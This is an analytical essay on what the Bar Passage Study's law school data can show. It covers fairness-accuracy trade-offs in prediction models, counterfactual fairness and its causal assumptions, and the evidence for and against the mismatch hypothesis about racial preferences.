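Predicting the same value for everyone can be hard to beat even when the outcome isn't pass or fail. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) predicts first-year law school grades for Black and white students. Its method reduces a causal measure of unfairness from 0.088 to 0.009, while the typical error rises only from 1.052 to 1.054. But the released grades are standardised within each school, so their standard deviation should be close to 1. Unless the study rescaled them, predicting the average grade for every student would give a typical error of about 1, lower than both 1.052 and 1.054.

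### What a trade-off curve needs to show

Le Quy and colleagues provide the most useful starting point for a curve because they report error rates for each group. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on first-time results without trying to make it fair. The table compares it with the constant classifier.

| | Constant classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 90.7% |
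| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 62.6% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 19.4 points |
| White passers predicted to pass | 100% | 99.6% |
| Non-white passers predicted to pass | 100% | 91.0% |
| White failures identified | 0% | 10.6% |
| Non-white failures identified | 0% | 52.5% |

In a test set of 6,240 students, the regression identifies roughly 185 of about 690 failures and wrongly predicts failure for about 85 students who pass. It therefore makes about 100 more correct predictions than a rule that predicts every student will pass, a gain of less than 2 points of accuracy. A method that restored fairness by predicting that every student will pass would lose only this small gain in accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would fall from 62.6 to 50 percent, the level of a rule with no information.

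Among students who failed, the model was far more likely to wrongly predict a pass for white students, and among those who passed, it was far more likely to wrongly predict failure for non-white students. Both errors would favour white applicants if the model were used to award places. If it were used to offer tutoring, however, it would miss nearly 90 percent of the white students who needed it. The single equalized odds figure, 50 points on Le Quy and colleagues' definition, does not show either of these effects.

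Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it fixes the relative weight of the two mistakes. On this data, it counts one missed failure as much as about eight false alarms. A school might have good reason to choose 2 or 20 instead, depending on what a tutoring place costs and how much harm a failed exam does.

AUC doesn't require a cut-off. It is 0.5 for the constant classifier, so it also shows when a model has stopped distinguishing between people. A single AUC for the whole dataset can still mislead, because it may be high partly because the model ranks one racial group above another. Coston trained a model to predict bar passage from LSAT score and UGPA, and its predictions had an AUC of 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.90 for race. It would make sense to report AUC within each group as well.

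For each group, Le Quy and colleagues plot the share of passers correctly predicted to pass against the share of failers wrongly predicted to pass, then measure the area between the two groups' curves. On the bar data this area is only 0.03, out of a possible 1. The model therefore ranks passers above failers about equally well in both groups, and the large equalized odds gap comes mostly from applying the same cut-off to groups with different score distributions. Separate cut-offs could remove much of the gap without changing the ranking within either group, but a school would then have to use race in each prediction.

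A curve of balanced accuracy or AUC against the fairness measure would be much more informative than the usual one, particularly with the constant classifier marked on it. A table beside it should give the number of people in each group who failed and how many of them the model identified. A typical test set has 92 Black examinees who never passed, so readers could see from the counts that a change of 1 percentage point in the share identified is about one person.

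### Are trade-offs inevitable?

The argument that fairness must reduce accuracy starts from the fact that no real model is perfect. Smith and colleagues explain that the most accurate available model usually makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. If nobody can improve its predictions for the worst-served group, the only way to equalise error rates is to make worse predictions for everyone else. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), for instance, a logistic regression on records of criminal defendants was correct for 89 percent of non-Black defendants and 81 percent of Black defendants. If 81 percent were the highest accuracy possible for Black defendants, equal accuracy would require lowering the figure for non-Black defendants to 81 percent.

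Critics of this argument reject its premise. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting bias in existing data, and their own property tax study found the same. Crude valuation models pull valuations towards the local average, which overvalues cheap houses. More information reduces this distortion, making valuations both more accurate and fairer. Smith and colleagues leave open whether better models would eventually reach a point where any further gain in accuracy made taxes less fair.

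The loss of accuracy also depends on the method used to achieve fairness. Bechavod and Ligett give an example in which half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 90 percent of the time, and one other feature matches it 80 percent of the time. The most accurate classifier uses group membership alone. It is wrong 10 percent of the time and is as unfair as possible by equalized odds. A model trained to be fair from the start uses the other feature instead, which removes the unfairness but makes it wrong 20 percent of the time. Someone who has only the first classifier's yes-or-no answers can make them fair only by replacing them with coin tosses, which are wrong 50 percent of the time. On the same data, fairness therefore adds 10 percentage points of error with one method and 40 with the other.

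For the bar results, how much accuracy a model must give up to be fair depends on the fairness measure. Better information could in principle keep improving both accuracy and equalized odds until the predictions are perfect. But when the groups are white and non-white, a model that satisfies demographic parity exactly can be right at most 98.1 percent of the time on the eventual result and 96.7 percent on the first-time result.

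Current models are well below those limits, at about 95 and 91 percent. It is therefore mathematically possible for a model to satisfy parity and be more accurate than any described here. Whether the recorded features are good enough to build one is an empirical question. The copy of the data that Le Quy and colleagues describe lacks one feature that might help, the region where a graduate took the exam.

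## What can causal models of fairness conclude from it?

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to another group, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups of people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and used the BPS as its main illustration.

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race been different. A test of this has to change the features that race influences as well as the entry in the race column. If race influences LSAT scores, the hypothetical student would also have a different LSAT score, so a model that uses the score but not race could still give a different prediction and fail the test.

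To work out what would change, a researcher needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first influences the second. Each feature also has an equation that gives its value from the features with arrows into it and from background factors, U, that race does not influence. A prediction Ŷ is fair if

P(Ŷ with race set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with race set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

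for every possible prediction and every other race a′. Here A is the student's actual race and X is the rest of the record. The calculation has three steps. The researcher infers the student's background factors from the actual record, changes race in the equations, and recalculates everything that race influences, including the prediction.

Including race can make a model fairer by this definition. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a price based on colour alone overcharges them. Adding race to a linear model corrects this, because the model can then isolate the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

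### Predicting first-year law grades

Kusner and colleagues predict the average first-year law school grade of 21,790 students from the BPS. In their causal graph, they draw arrows from race and sex to UGPA, LSAT score and first-year grades, because they believe that social factors bias all three. A prediction is certain to be fair if it uses only variables that race and sex do not influence. No recorded feature in this graph meets that condition, so they construct substitutes in two ways.

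One model, called Fair K, adds a hidden variable for the student's knowledge, K, which influences both scores and the first-year grades but has no connection with race or sex:

UGPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

first-year grades ~ Normal(w₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

R is race, S is sex, and the lower-case letters and σ are numbers estimated from the data. A Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts. Software computes which values of K are plausible for each student, and a regression then predicts grades from K alone.

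The other model, Fair Add, leaves the hidden causes unspecified. It predicts UGPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then uses the residuals to predict grades. The residuals are the differences between each student's actual and predicted scores.

| Model | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | UGPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Race-blind | UGPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of UGPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
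| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation of grades. The table doesn't include the error from predicting the same grade for everyone, which is needed to judge the fair models' apparently small loss of accuracy. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports this error for a slightly different sample of 20,412 white, Black and Asian students. It is 0.952, compared with 0.896 for the full model, 0.909 for the race-blind model and 0.932 for a version of Fair K. The full model explains about 11 percent of the variance in grades, the race-blind model 9 percent and the fair model 4 percent, so the fair model loses more than half of the full model's already low predictive power.

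Whether this is a real drawback depends on what the grades measure. If the recorded grades partly reflect unfair treatment, as Kusner and colleagues believe, a fair model should not reproduce that part, and so it will have a higher error on those grades. Even then, a school using the fair model to look for students at risk of low grades would lose useful information.

### One student under the residual method

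Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving sex aside, that white students average a UGPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 38, while Black students average 2.9 and 30. A Black student has a UGPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 34, so the residuals are +0.2 and +4. The two models below predict first-year grades in standard deviations from the average:

fair prediction = 0.5 × UGPA residual + 0.05 × LSAT residual

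race-blind prediction = 0.5 × (UGPA − 3.2) + 0.05 × (LSAT − 37)

To find the counterfactual, the researcher keeps the residuals and adds them to the white averages:

| | Actual record | Had the student been white |
|---|---|---|
| UGPA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| LSAT | 34 | 42 |
| Residuals | +0.2 and +4 | +0.2 and +4 |
| Fair prediction | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Race-blind prediction | −0.20 | +0.40 |

The fair prediction stays the same, while the race-blind prediction rises by 0.6. A white classmate who also has a UGPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 34 has residuals of −0.2 and −4, so the fair prediction for this student is −0.30. The two students have identical records, but their fair predictions differ by 0.6 because the method compares each student with the average of their own group.

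### Is this demographic parity under another name?

The residuals average zero within each racial group, so the average fair prediction is the same for every group. But Black students' law school grades in the BPS average more than a standard deviation below those of white students. The fair model therefore predicts higher grades for Black students, on average, than they received.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially the same. The claim holds in one direction. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, prove that, under the kind of causal model normally used in this field, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity on the data used to fit that model.

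Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose a model reversed the sign of the fair prediction for every Black student and left white students' predictions unchanged. If the residuals have the same symmetric distribution in both groups, the predictions would still satisfy parity. But the student in the example would receive −0.30 as a Black student and +0.30 as a white one.

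*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* shows that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students with the same hidden ability, which is a stricter condition than demographic parity across all students.

### What newer methods add

The optimal-transport method uses that result to correct the predictions of a model that is already trained. It divides students into narrow bands of estimated ability. Within each band, it ranks each student's predicted grade among those of the same racial group, then replaces that prediction with the average of the groups' predictions at the same rank. The study tests the method with two estimates of ability, the K of Kusner and colleagues and one from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden numbers.

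| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| K | Enforce overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| K | New method | 1.054 | 0.009 |
| Autoencoder | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | Enforce overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Autoencoder | New method | 1.002 | 0.20 |

All of these figures are ratios to the uncorrected model's results, so an error of 1.054 means 5.4 percent more error than that model, not that the method does worse than predicting the average grade for everyone. With K as the measure of ability, the new method removes 99 percent of the unfairness. Enforcing overall parity removes 91 percent at almost the same error, although the study describes this baseline as failing to reduce unfairness.

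With the autoencoder, the new method removes only 80 percent of the unfairness, and the overall parity correction makes the unfairness more than 16 times as large. The choice of ability estimate matters far more here than the choice between the two corrections, and there is no record of anyone's true ability to check either estimate against.

Other researchers try to avoid specifying a graph. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 1.5 million artificial data-generating processes. For each process, they knew what the outcome would have been without the protected attribute's influence, and the model learned to predict that outcome from the biased data. Users can then apply the model to a new dataset without supplying a graph.

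Measuring whether the predictions are fair still requires a graph. For the law school data, Robertson and colleagues took the graph of Kusner and colleagues and added arrows from UGPA to LSAT score and from LSAT score to first-year grades, reasoning that college comes before the LSAT and the LSAT before law school. Race can then affect first-year grades both directly and through UGPA and LSAT score. Under this graph, changing a student's race moved FairPFN's prediction by less than 0.01 on average and by less than 0.05 for every student. FairPFN's predictions were also more strongly correlated with sex than an ordinary model's, because the method removes the influence of only one protected attribute.

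Ma and colleagues' method learns without a causal graph. Its error is 0.909, the same as the race-blind model's, and its measured unfairness is far lower. But they measured unfairness with Kusner and colleagues' graph, so this result too is only as reliable as that graph.

### Privilege scores

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, use causal models to measure disadvantage. They predict whether a student passes the bar exam, using 22,407 records and dividing students into Black and non-Black. A student's privilege score is

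predicted chance of passing in the real world − predicted chance in a world where race has no effect

To approximate the second world, they remove the estimated effect of race from UGPA, LSAT scores and bar results, and train a second model on the adjusted data. They then divide each score between the features. To do this, they remove race's effect on UGPA and on LSAT score one at a time, in both orders, and average the changes in the prediction.

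| Part of the score | Average for Black students |
|---|---|
| Through LSAT score | −11.1 points |
| Through UGPA | −2.2 points |
| Not explained by either | −1.5 points |
| Total | −14.9 points |

Individual scores range from about −40 points at the 5th percentile to just above zero at the 95th. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores.

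The evidence does not support that conclusion. The total is fairly close to the 18.3-point gap in eventual pass rates between Black students and everyone else, and eventual passage is probably the outcome they used. Their graph attributes any difference between the groups to race, so the total largely restates the gap. The LSAT's large share is unsurprising, because LSAT scores differ more between Black and white students than UGPA does, and they predict the bar result better. If the LSAT mainly reflects preparation that also helps on the bar exam, coaching that raised scores without improving that preparation would not change pass rates.

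Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong graph can distort the scores. When they left out one arrow in a simulation, their preferred method remained almost unbiased, though its mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.017. This is reassuring about a missing arrow, but the simulation did not include a hidden cause of both race and the outcome.

### Why the data cannot choose the graph

The order of events rules out some arrows, since law school grades cannot affect an LSAT score from the year before, but many graphs remain possible. Some of the differences between these graphs do not affect predictions. In a linear version of the residual method, for example, adding an arrow from UGPA to LSAT score changes how the model divides the information between the two residuals, but together they contain the same information, so the final predictions are identical.

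Other differences between causal graphs change the prediction. Suppose race has no effect on LSAT scores, and the groups' scores differ because of family wealth, which is correlated with race. The graph then has no arrow from race to the LSAT, so a fair model may use the score unadjusted. With the same invented weights, the Black student's prediction becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (34 − 37) = −0.05, down from +0.30. Both graphs can produce the same correlation between race and LSAT scores, so we cannot tell from the data which prediction is fair.

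The knowledge variable, K, is equally hard to test. Once race and sex are accounted for, there are three correlations among UGPA, LSAT score and first-year grades, and a linear version of the model has three weights on K to fit them. The model will fit almost any set of positive correlations, so a good fit is no evidence that a single knowledge variable influences all three measures.

Kusner and colleagues write that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, that even experiments could not generally determine which set is correct, and that researchers should treat the untested parts of a model as provisional conjectures. In their own fairness check, they assume that the Fair K graph is true. On that assumption, the full model is unfair by race, and the race-blind model is less so. Both models look fair by sex, because sex has little effect on either score in the fitted model.

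Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, offer a partial remedy. Kusner and Silva are among the co-authors. They build a fair model on the assumption that the background factors behind UGPA and LSAT score are unrelated, then calculate how unfair it would be if a hidden cause linked them. For each student, they compare

(prediction from the actual record − prediction from the counterfactual record)²

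and average the result. On the law school data, unfairness rises quickly once they allow a slight correlation, then grows slowly until the correlation is nearly perfect. It never reaches the level they report for the full and race-blind models, which they take as evidence that an imperfect causal model is better than none.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues used a different measure for the full and race-blind models, the average squared distance from the fair model's predictions. By that measure, even a model that predicted the same grade for everyone would count as unfair, although it would satisfy counterfactual fairness. The method is more useful for showing how quickly one model's fairness declines as its assumptions fail.

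### Everyone in the file had already been admitted

The usual causal models assume that background factors such as ability are independent of race and sex among the people in the data. Fawkes and colleagues show that this assumption is strong. In a randomised trial, the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without treatment, because people were assigned to the groups at random. The assumption similarly implies that if the men in the law school data had been born female, their UGPAs and LSAT scores would on average match those of the women in the data.

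Even if that were true of everyone at birth, it would probably not be true of law students. Take two groups of 100 young people, half of whom have high ability in each group. In group A, 50 people with high ability and 30 others reach law school. Group B faces more obstacles, and only 30 with high ability and 5 others get there. Among those who arrive, 62.5 percent of group A and 86 percent of group B have high ability. A model that assumes equal ability in the two groups would underrate the students from group B. (Admissions preferences for group B could have the opposite effect, so the direction of the error is hard to know in advance.)

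Fawkes and colleagues make the same point using disability as an example. Someone who can study only half as many hours as others, but still earns the grades to apply to law school, is probably exceptional. The standard method compares this applicant with other disabled applicants, who have all overcome the same obstacle, and so treats the applicant as average.

Their proof covers sex and selection from the general population. They leave out race because they do not think the assumption is reasonable for race even before selection. They treat the people in the data as applicants, but the BPS contains only admitted applicants who enrolled, so it reflects more selection than their argument requires.

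One way to avoid the problem is to imagine that the applicant's race or sex changed only at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues reply that the applicant's UGPA and LSAT score would already be fixed by then, so the right test would change only the race column, and any model that doesn't use race as an input would pass it.

### Can race be changed on its own?

Some philosophers and legal scholars have an objection that would remain even if the data covered the whole population. In the United States, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues, summarising this debate, ask whether a counterfactual that changes a person's race should change those things too.

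Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that anyone who uses counterfactuals about a person's race must first explain what the race variable stands for. On the constructivist view, which they describe as the most popular in the social sciences, racial categories are a social reality bound up with historical differences in resources and opportunity. It is then unclear what it would mean to change a student's race and hold the rest of the student's background constant. If race is instead a separate trait, the counterfactual makes more sense, but family wealth is then correlated with race without being caused by it, and the standard causal graph is wrong.

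Kusner and colleagues answer that changing race is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They point to experiments that change how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomising the names on job applications. They also say that denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive, because the justification for calling outcomes unfair is that plausible chains of cause and effect lead from race to those outcomes.

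The job experiments are good evidence that perceived race can affect a decision. But they change only perceived race at a single moment and leave the applicant's education the same, whereas the law school example changes UGPA and LSAT scores that took years to form. The experiments therefore support the narrower test, which changes only the race column, better than they support the test Kusner and colleagues use.

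Kusner and colleagues answer the objection about family background by arguing that a parent's race should also count as a protected attribute if it influences the child's. Fawkes and colleagues respond that the parent's race is correlated with the same advantages and disadvantages a generation earlier, so the problem recurs. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) holds race fixed and examines what different starting conditions could have led to a different outcome. It finds that on the law school data this approach can lead to different conclusions about which models are fair.

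The defenders' best argument is that every fairness measure depends on some view of how the disparities arose, and a graph makes that view explicit so others can dispute it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes this case and warns that a fairness standard that conflicts with the real causes can do harm. Kusner and colleagues also recommend methods that keep a model approximately fair under several competing graphs. On the law school data, those graphs should include one in which family background explains part of the LSAT gap, because that change moved the invented student from above average to below average.

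## Can it show whether racial preferences helped or harmed Black students?

The BPS, combined with admission figures from the same year, is fairly good evidence that ending racial preferences would have reduced the number of Black lawyers from the class of 1991. It is much weaker evidence about the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that students whose credentials are far below their classmates' learn less and fail the bar more often than they would at a less selective school. Preferences could lower some students' chances of passing and still increase the number of Black lawyers, because without them some people would not attend law school.

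### Sander's argument

Sander set out the case against preferences in *A Systemic Analysis of Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* (2004) and restated it in *A Reply to Critics* (2005). According to the reply, schools admit white applicants mainly on LSAT scores and UGPA, and Black applicants on the same two measures with a large bonus added. A Black student is therefore usually at a more selective school than a white student with the same record. At twenty schools that Sander had surveyed separately, Black students averaged 135 points below their white classmates on a 1,000-point index of LSAT scores and UGPA.

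Sander found that Black and white students at the same school with the same credentials earn about the same grades. If so, many Black students are near the bottom of the class because preferences placed them among classmates with stronger credentials.

The last step links grades to the bar exam. Sander's main regression predicts bar passage from law school grades, school tier, LSAT score, UGPA, gender and race. Once the equation includes law school grades, race predicts almost nothing. Grades have a larger coefficient than tier when both are on a common scale. Sander concluded that a student at risk of poor grades would do better at a less selective school, because low grades lower the chance of passing by more than a more selective school raises it.

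A large racial gap remains when the model omits law school grades. Sander reports that the gap between Black and white students in graduation and bar passage is more than twice as large as LSAT scores and UGPA can explain, and attributes most of the unexplained part to racial preferences.

Critics found that, in the second step, Sander had counted as white the students who gave no race. When they separated the two groups, Black students turned out to have earned slightly lower grades than their credentials predicted. Sander accepted that this could account for 6 to 10 percent of the gap in grades, which leaves his argument largely intact.

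Sander also projected how many Black lawyers there would be without preferences. Wightman had estimated that 14 percent of the Black applicants admitted in 2001 would have received no offers if their chances had matched those of white applicants with similar scores. Sander assumed that the other 86 percent would still enrol, mostly at less selective schools, and would graduate and pass the bar at higher rates. On these assumptions, the class that entered in 2001 would have produced 7.9 percent more Black lawyers.

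### Would there have been more Black lawyers?

Chambers and colleagues said they would not support affirmative action as law schools then practised it if ending it would increase the number of Black lawyers. Their main objection to the projection is its choice of year. Wightman's method groups applicants by LSAT score and UGPA, then applies each group's white admission rate to its Black applicants. Chambers and colleagues repeated this for every year from 1991 to 2004.

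The last column below is a rough calculation from their results. It takes the 57 percent of Black entrants in 1991 who graduated and passed a bar exam within two years, and asks how high that share would have to be among the remaining students to keep the number of Black lawyers the same:

share needed = 57% ÷ (1 − fall in admissions)

| Year | Total applicants | Fall in Black applicants admitted anywhere | Share needed |
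|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 99,327 | 52.5% | 120% |
| 1998 | 71,726 | 10.6% | 64% |
| 2001 | 77,235 | 14.1% | 66% |
| 2004 | 100,604 | 32.5% | 84% |

For the class in the BPS, the number of Black lawyers would have fallen even if every remaining Black student had passed. In 2004, the remaining students would have had to do slightly better than white entrants in 1991, of whom 83 percent succeeded. Only in years like 1998 and 2001 does an increase look possible. (The calculation assumes that enrolments fall in line with admissions and applies the 1991 success rate to every year.)

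The result depends so much on the year because competition for places varied. When many people with high scores apply, schools admit fewer white applicants with low scores, so the method admits fewer Black applicants with those scores too. In 2001, it would have admitted 81 percent of the Black applicants with LSAT scores in the 140s who actually got in, compared with 52 percent in 2004.

Chambers and colleagues also doubt that everyone who could still get into some law school would go. Using a second method, Wightman estimated that 38 percent of the Black applicants admitted in 2001 would have been rejected by every school they actually applied to. Sander dismissed this figure because he thought those applicants would have applied to different schools. Chambers and colleagues' best estimate is that ending preferences would reduce the number of new Black lawyers by 30 to 40 percent.

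Actual bans on affirmative action seem to have had a smaller effect on enrolment than that. Brooks, Rozema and Sanga (2024), in *Racial Diversity and Affirmative Action in American Law Schools*, studied twelve state-level bans and found that they reduced racial diversity by 17 percent, entirely because fewer Black and Hispanic students enrolled. But applicants can still go to another state when one state has a ban, so a national ban could have a larger effect.

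Lempert, Kidder and colleagues (2006), in *Affirmative Action in American Law Schools*, point out that Sander, in his later work, concentrates on first-time passes and says little about eventual ones. He does so because he thinks the first attempt better reflects what a student learned in law school. He may be right, but a forecast of the number of lawyers has to use eventual passes, which support the mismatch hypothesis less well.

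### The problem with controlling for law school grades

Daniel Ho makes the most damaging criticism of Sander's main regression in *Why Affirmative Action Does Not Cause Black Students To Fail the Bar* (2005). He points out that the choice of school affects a student's grades, as Sander himself argues, so a regression that holds grades constant cannot measure the full effect of the school. Ho compares this error, called post-treatment bias, to studying whether smoking kills people while holding the health of their lungs constant.

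Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student will score 60 on the bar exam after attending either of two schools. The average classmate will score 70 at the more selective school and 60 at the other, and the standard deviation at both is 10. If grades reflect the same knowledge as the exam, the student's standardised grade is −1 at the first school and 0 at the second. At both schools,

bar score = school average + 10 × standardised grade

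Moving to the less selective school raises the second term by 10 points but lowers the school average by 10, so the score stays at 60. To find the effect of moving, a researcher has to know how much the grade would change, then add the effects of the changes in grade and tier. Sander compared the sizes of the coefficients on grades and tier, which does not show the effect of moving.

When Ho removed law school grades from Sander's regression, school tier no longer had a detectable effect on bar passage. Sander has since accepted much of the criticism. In *A Response to Thaxton*, Sander (2023) calls Ho's point about grades reasonable, and his newer models leave grades out.

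The original regression also seems to imply more than a harm from racial preferences. Thaxton (2020), in *How Not to Lie About Affirmative Action*, quotes the economists Peter Arcidiacono and Michael Lovenheim, who note that Sander's estimates, taken at face value, mean that attending a more elite school lowers anyone's chance of passing the bar, whatever their race or credentials. That would be an argument against selective law schools rather than against racial preferences.

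Sander offered a different kind of evidence in 2005. The table gives the percentage of students who graduated and passed the bar on the first attempt, by first-year class rank. Tier 1 is the most selective.

| Position in class | Tier 6 | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% | 10 | 10 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 59 |
| Next 5% | 21 | 36 | 40 | 51 | 68 | 74 |
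| Next 5% | 19 | 42 | 56 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| Just below the middle | 43 | 81 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 99 |

Sander reads down the columns and sees results improve so steeply just above the bottom of the class that he thinks something must be going wrong in the education of the students at the bottom. Lempert and colleagues read across the rows and see that students with the same class position do as well or better at more selective schools.

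Neither reading settles the matter, because the table cannot show how far a particular student would rise by moving to a less selective school. In the bottom 5 percent of a tier 2 school, a third of students succeed. If one of them moved to tier 3 and rose into the next 5 percent, the table suggests a better chance of success (51 percent). If the student remained in the bottom 5 percent, it suggests a slightly worse one (27 percent). Both figures assume that the student would learn as much as the people already in that position.

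### Comparing similar students at different schools

Another way to test for mismatch is to compare students with the same credentials at schools of different selectivity. Ho matched students on race, gender, LSAT score and UGPA (to a tenth of a point), then compared those in each tier with those in the tier below. None of the five comparisons among Black students showed a statistically significant effect. In a longer version of the analysis, Ho matched on 180 variables and again found no evidence of mismatch.

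The comparisons for white students used between 546 and 11,177 people, but those for Black students used between 29 and 247. If half of the 247 were in each tier and they passed at the overall Black rate of 77.6 percent, the margin of error would be about 10 points. With 48 students, it would be about 24 points. Ho replies that sample size is not the whole explanation, since the estimates are mostly close to zero. That makes a very large effect less likely, but these comparisons could easily miss a loss of 5 or 10 points.

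In *Does Affirmative Action Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers?*, Ayres and Brooks (2005) took a similar approach but measured each student's tier relative to the tier that a typical white student with similar credentials attended. They also examined students who got into their first-choice school. They found no compelling evidence that affirmative action had reduced the number of Black lawyers. As Thaxton emphasises, they warned that the data would not support a definitive conclusion on either side.

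The first-choice test was meant to address a weakness in comparisons between tiers. If two applicants have the same LSAT score and UGPA but only one gets into a highly selective school, that applicant may also have better references or a harder college degree, and may be more likely to pass the bar for that reason. The test compares students who attend their first-choice school with students who get into their first choice but go elsewhere. If the two groups are otherwise similar, the comparison shows the effect of the school.

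Sander ran a version of this test and found support for mismatch. Lempert and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that finding. Less selective schools may attract strong applicants with scholarships, which they award on more than test scores, so students who go to their second choice could be better prepared than their records suggest. By Sander's own account, the finding would also change if just twelve second-choice students had different bar results. Ayres and Brooks compared only Black students who had been admitted to more than one school, and found no mismatch.

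The two sides still dispute this test. Sander later reported that the work of Ayres, Brooks and Ho supported mismatch once its errors were corrected. Ayres, Brooks and Shelley (2022) rejected that conclusion in *Affirmative Action Still Hasn't Been Shown to Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers*. The result can change with twelve students or a different definition of "first choice", so it is too fragile to support a policy.

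### Two comparisons with opposite biases

Rothstein and Yoon recognised that no single comparison in these data was free of bias, so they used two whose errors should run in opposite directions. For each student, they define the effect of a more selective school as

τ = outcome at a more selective school − outcome at a less selective school

Nobody can observe how the same student would have done at both a more selective and a less selective school. The first estimate compares students of the same race and similar credentials at more and less selective schools. It probably makes selective schools look better than they are, because those schools choose students with strengths that the data don't record. The second estimate compares Black and white students with similar credentials. The Black students usually attend more selective schools, so any harm from selectivity should appear as worse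 results for them. This estimate probably makes selective schools look more harmful than they are, because it also counts any other disadvantage that Black students face as an effect of selectivity. The true effect should lie between the two estimates.

In the first comparison, students at more selective schools ranked lower in their classes but were more likely to graduate, equally likely to pass the bar, and better paid afterwards. In the second, Black students were less likely than similar white students to graduate or pass the bar, but got better jobs. The better jobs may partly reflect employers' own affirmative action, so they are weak evidence of how much these students learned.

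The shortfall in graduation and bar passage was concentrated among students in the bottom fifth on entering credentials. In the other four fifths, Black students did as well as or better than similar white students on everything except class rank. Since this comparison tends to exaggerate the effects of mismatch, it is good evidence that mismatch did not lower bar passage among better-qualified Black students.

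But three quarters of the Black students are in the bottom fifth, where the two comparisons disagree. Rothstein and Yoon suggest an explanation other than mismatch. Law schools rejected most applicants with such low credentials, especially white ones, so the few white students who got in may have had unusual strengths. We can't tell from the data whether this explains the whole shortfall. For most Black students in the BPS, Rothstein and Yoon's results are compatible with some mismatch or none.

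### The case for mismatch

In 2007, the law professor Katherine Barnes published an analysis of the BPS that found no mismatch effect. Sander, the economist Doug Williams and others could not reproduce it, and in 2011 Barnes published a correction acknowledging errors. The 2007 figures therefore cannot be used as evidence against Sander.

*Do Racial Preferences Affect Minority Learning in Law Schools?* (Williams, 2013) tries to correct for two problems that could hide mismatch in the BPS: the poor measure of school selectivity and the unrecorded strengths of students at selective schools. Williams found much more evidence of mismatch than earlier researchers had, with effects large enough to explain the racial gaps that remain after accounting for credentials. The corrections rest on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the BPS, but they address real weaknesses in the studies that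 found no evidence of mismatch.

Arcidiacono and Lovenheim reviewed the debate in 2016. *Mismatch and Bar Passage* (Sander and Steinbuch, 2020) quotes their conclusion that there was "fairly convincing" evidence, particularly for first-time passage, that moving Black students to less selective schools would increase bar passage. Arcidiacono and Lovenheim added that one could also argue that the data were too noisy for any firm conclusion. This is probably the most favourable assessment of the mismatch hypothesis by people outside the original dispute.

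Sander and Robert Steinbuch, a law professor in Arkansas, then collected new data that include each student's school. In his 2023 response, Sander names the three schools: UCLA, the University of California, Davis, and the Bowen School of Law in Little Rock, Arkansas. The table shows first-time pass rates by LSAT score, with the number of examinees in brackets.

| LSAT score | UCLA (median 164) | Davis (median 160) | Little Rock (median 152) |
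|---|---|---|---|
| 150–152 | 22% (9) | 51% (37) | 79% (149) |
| 153–155 | 39% (18) | 71% (76) | 79% (165) |
| 156–158 | 67% (27) | 79% (179) | 86% (99) |
| 159–161 | 88% (60) | 85% (305) | 87% (68) |

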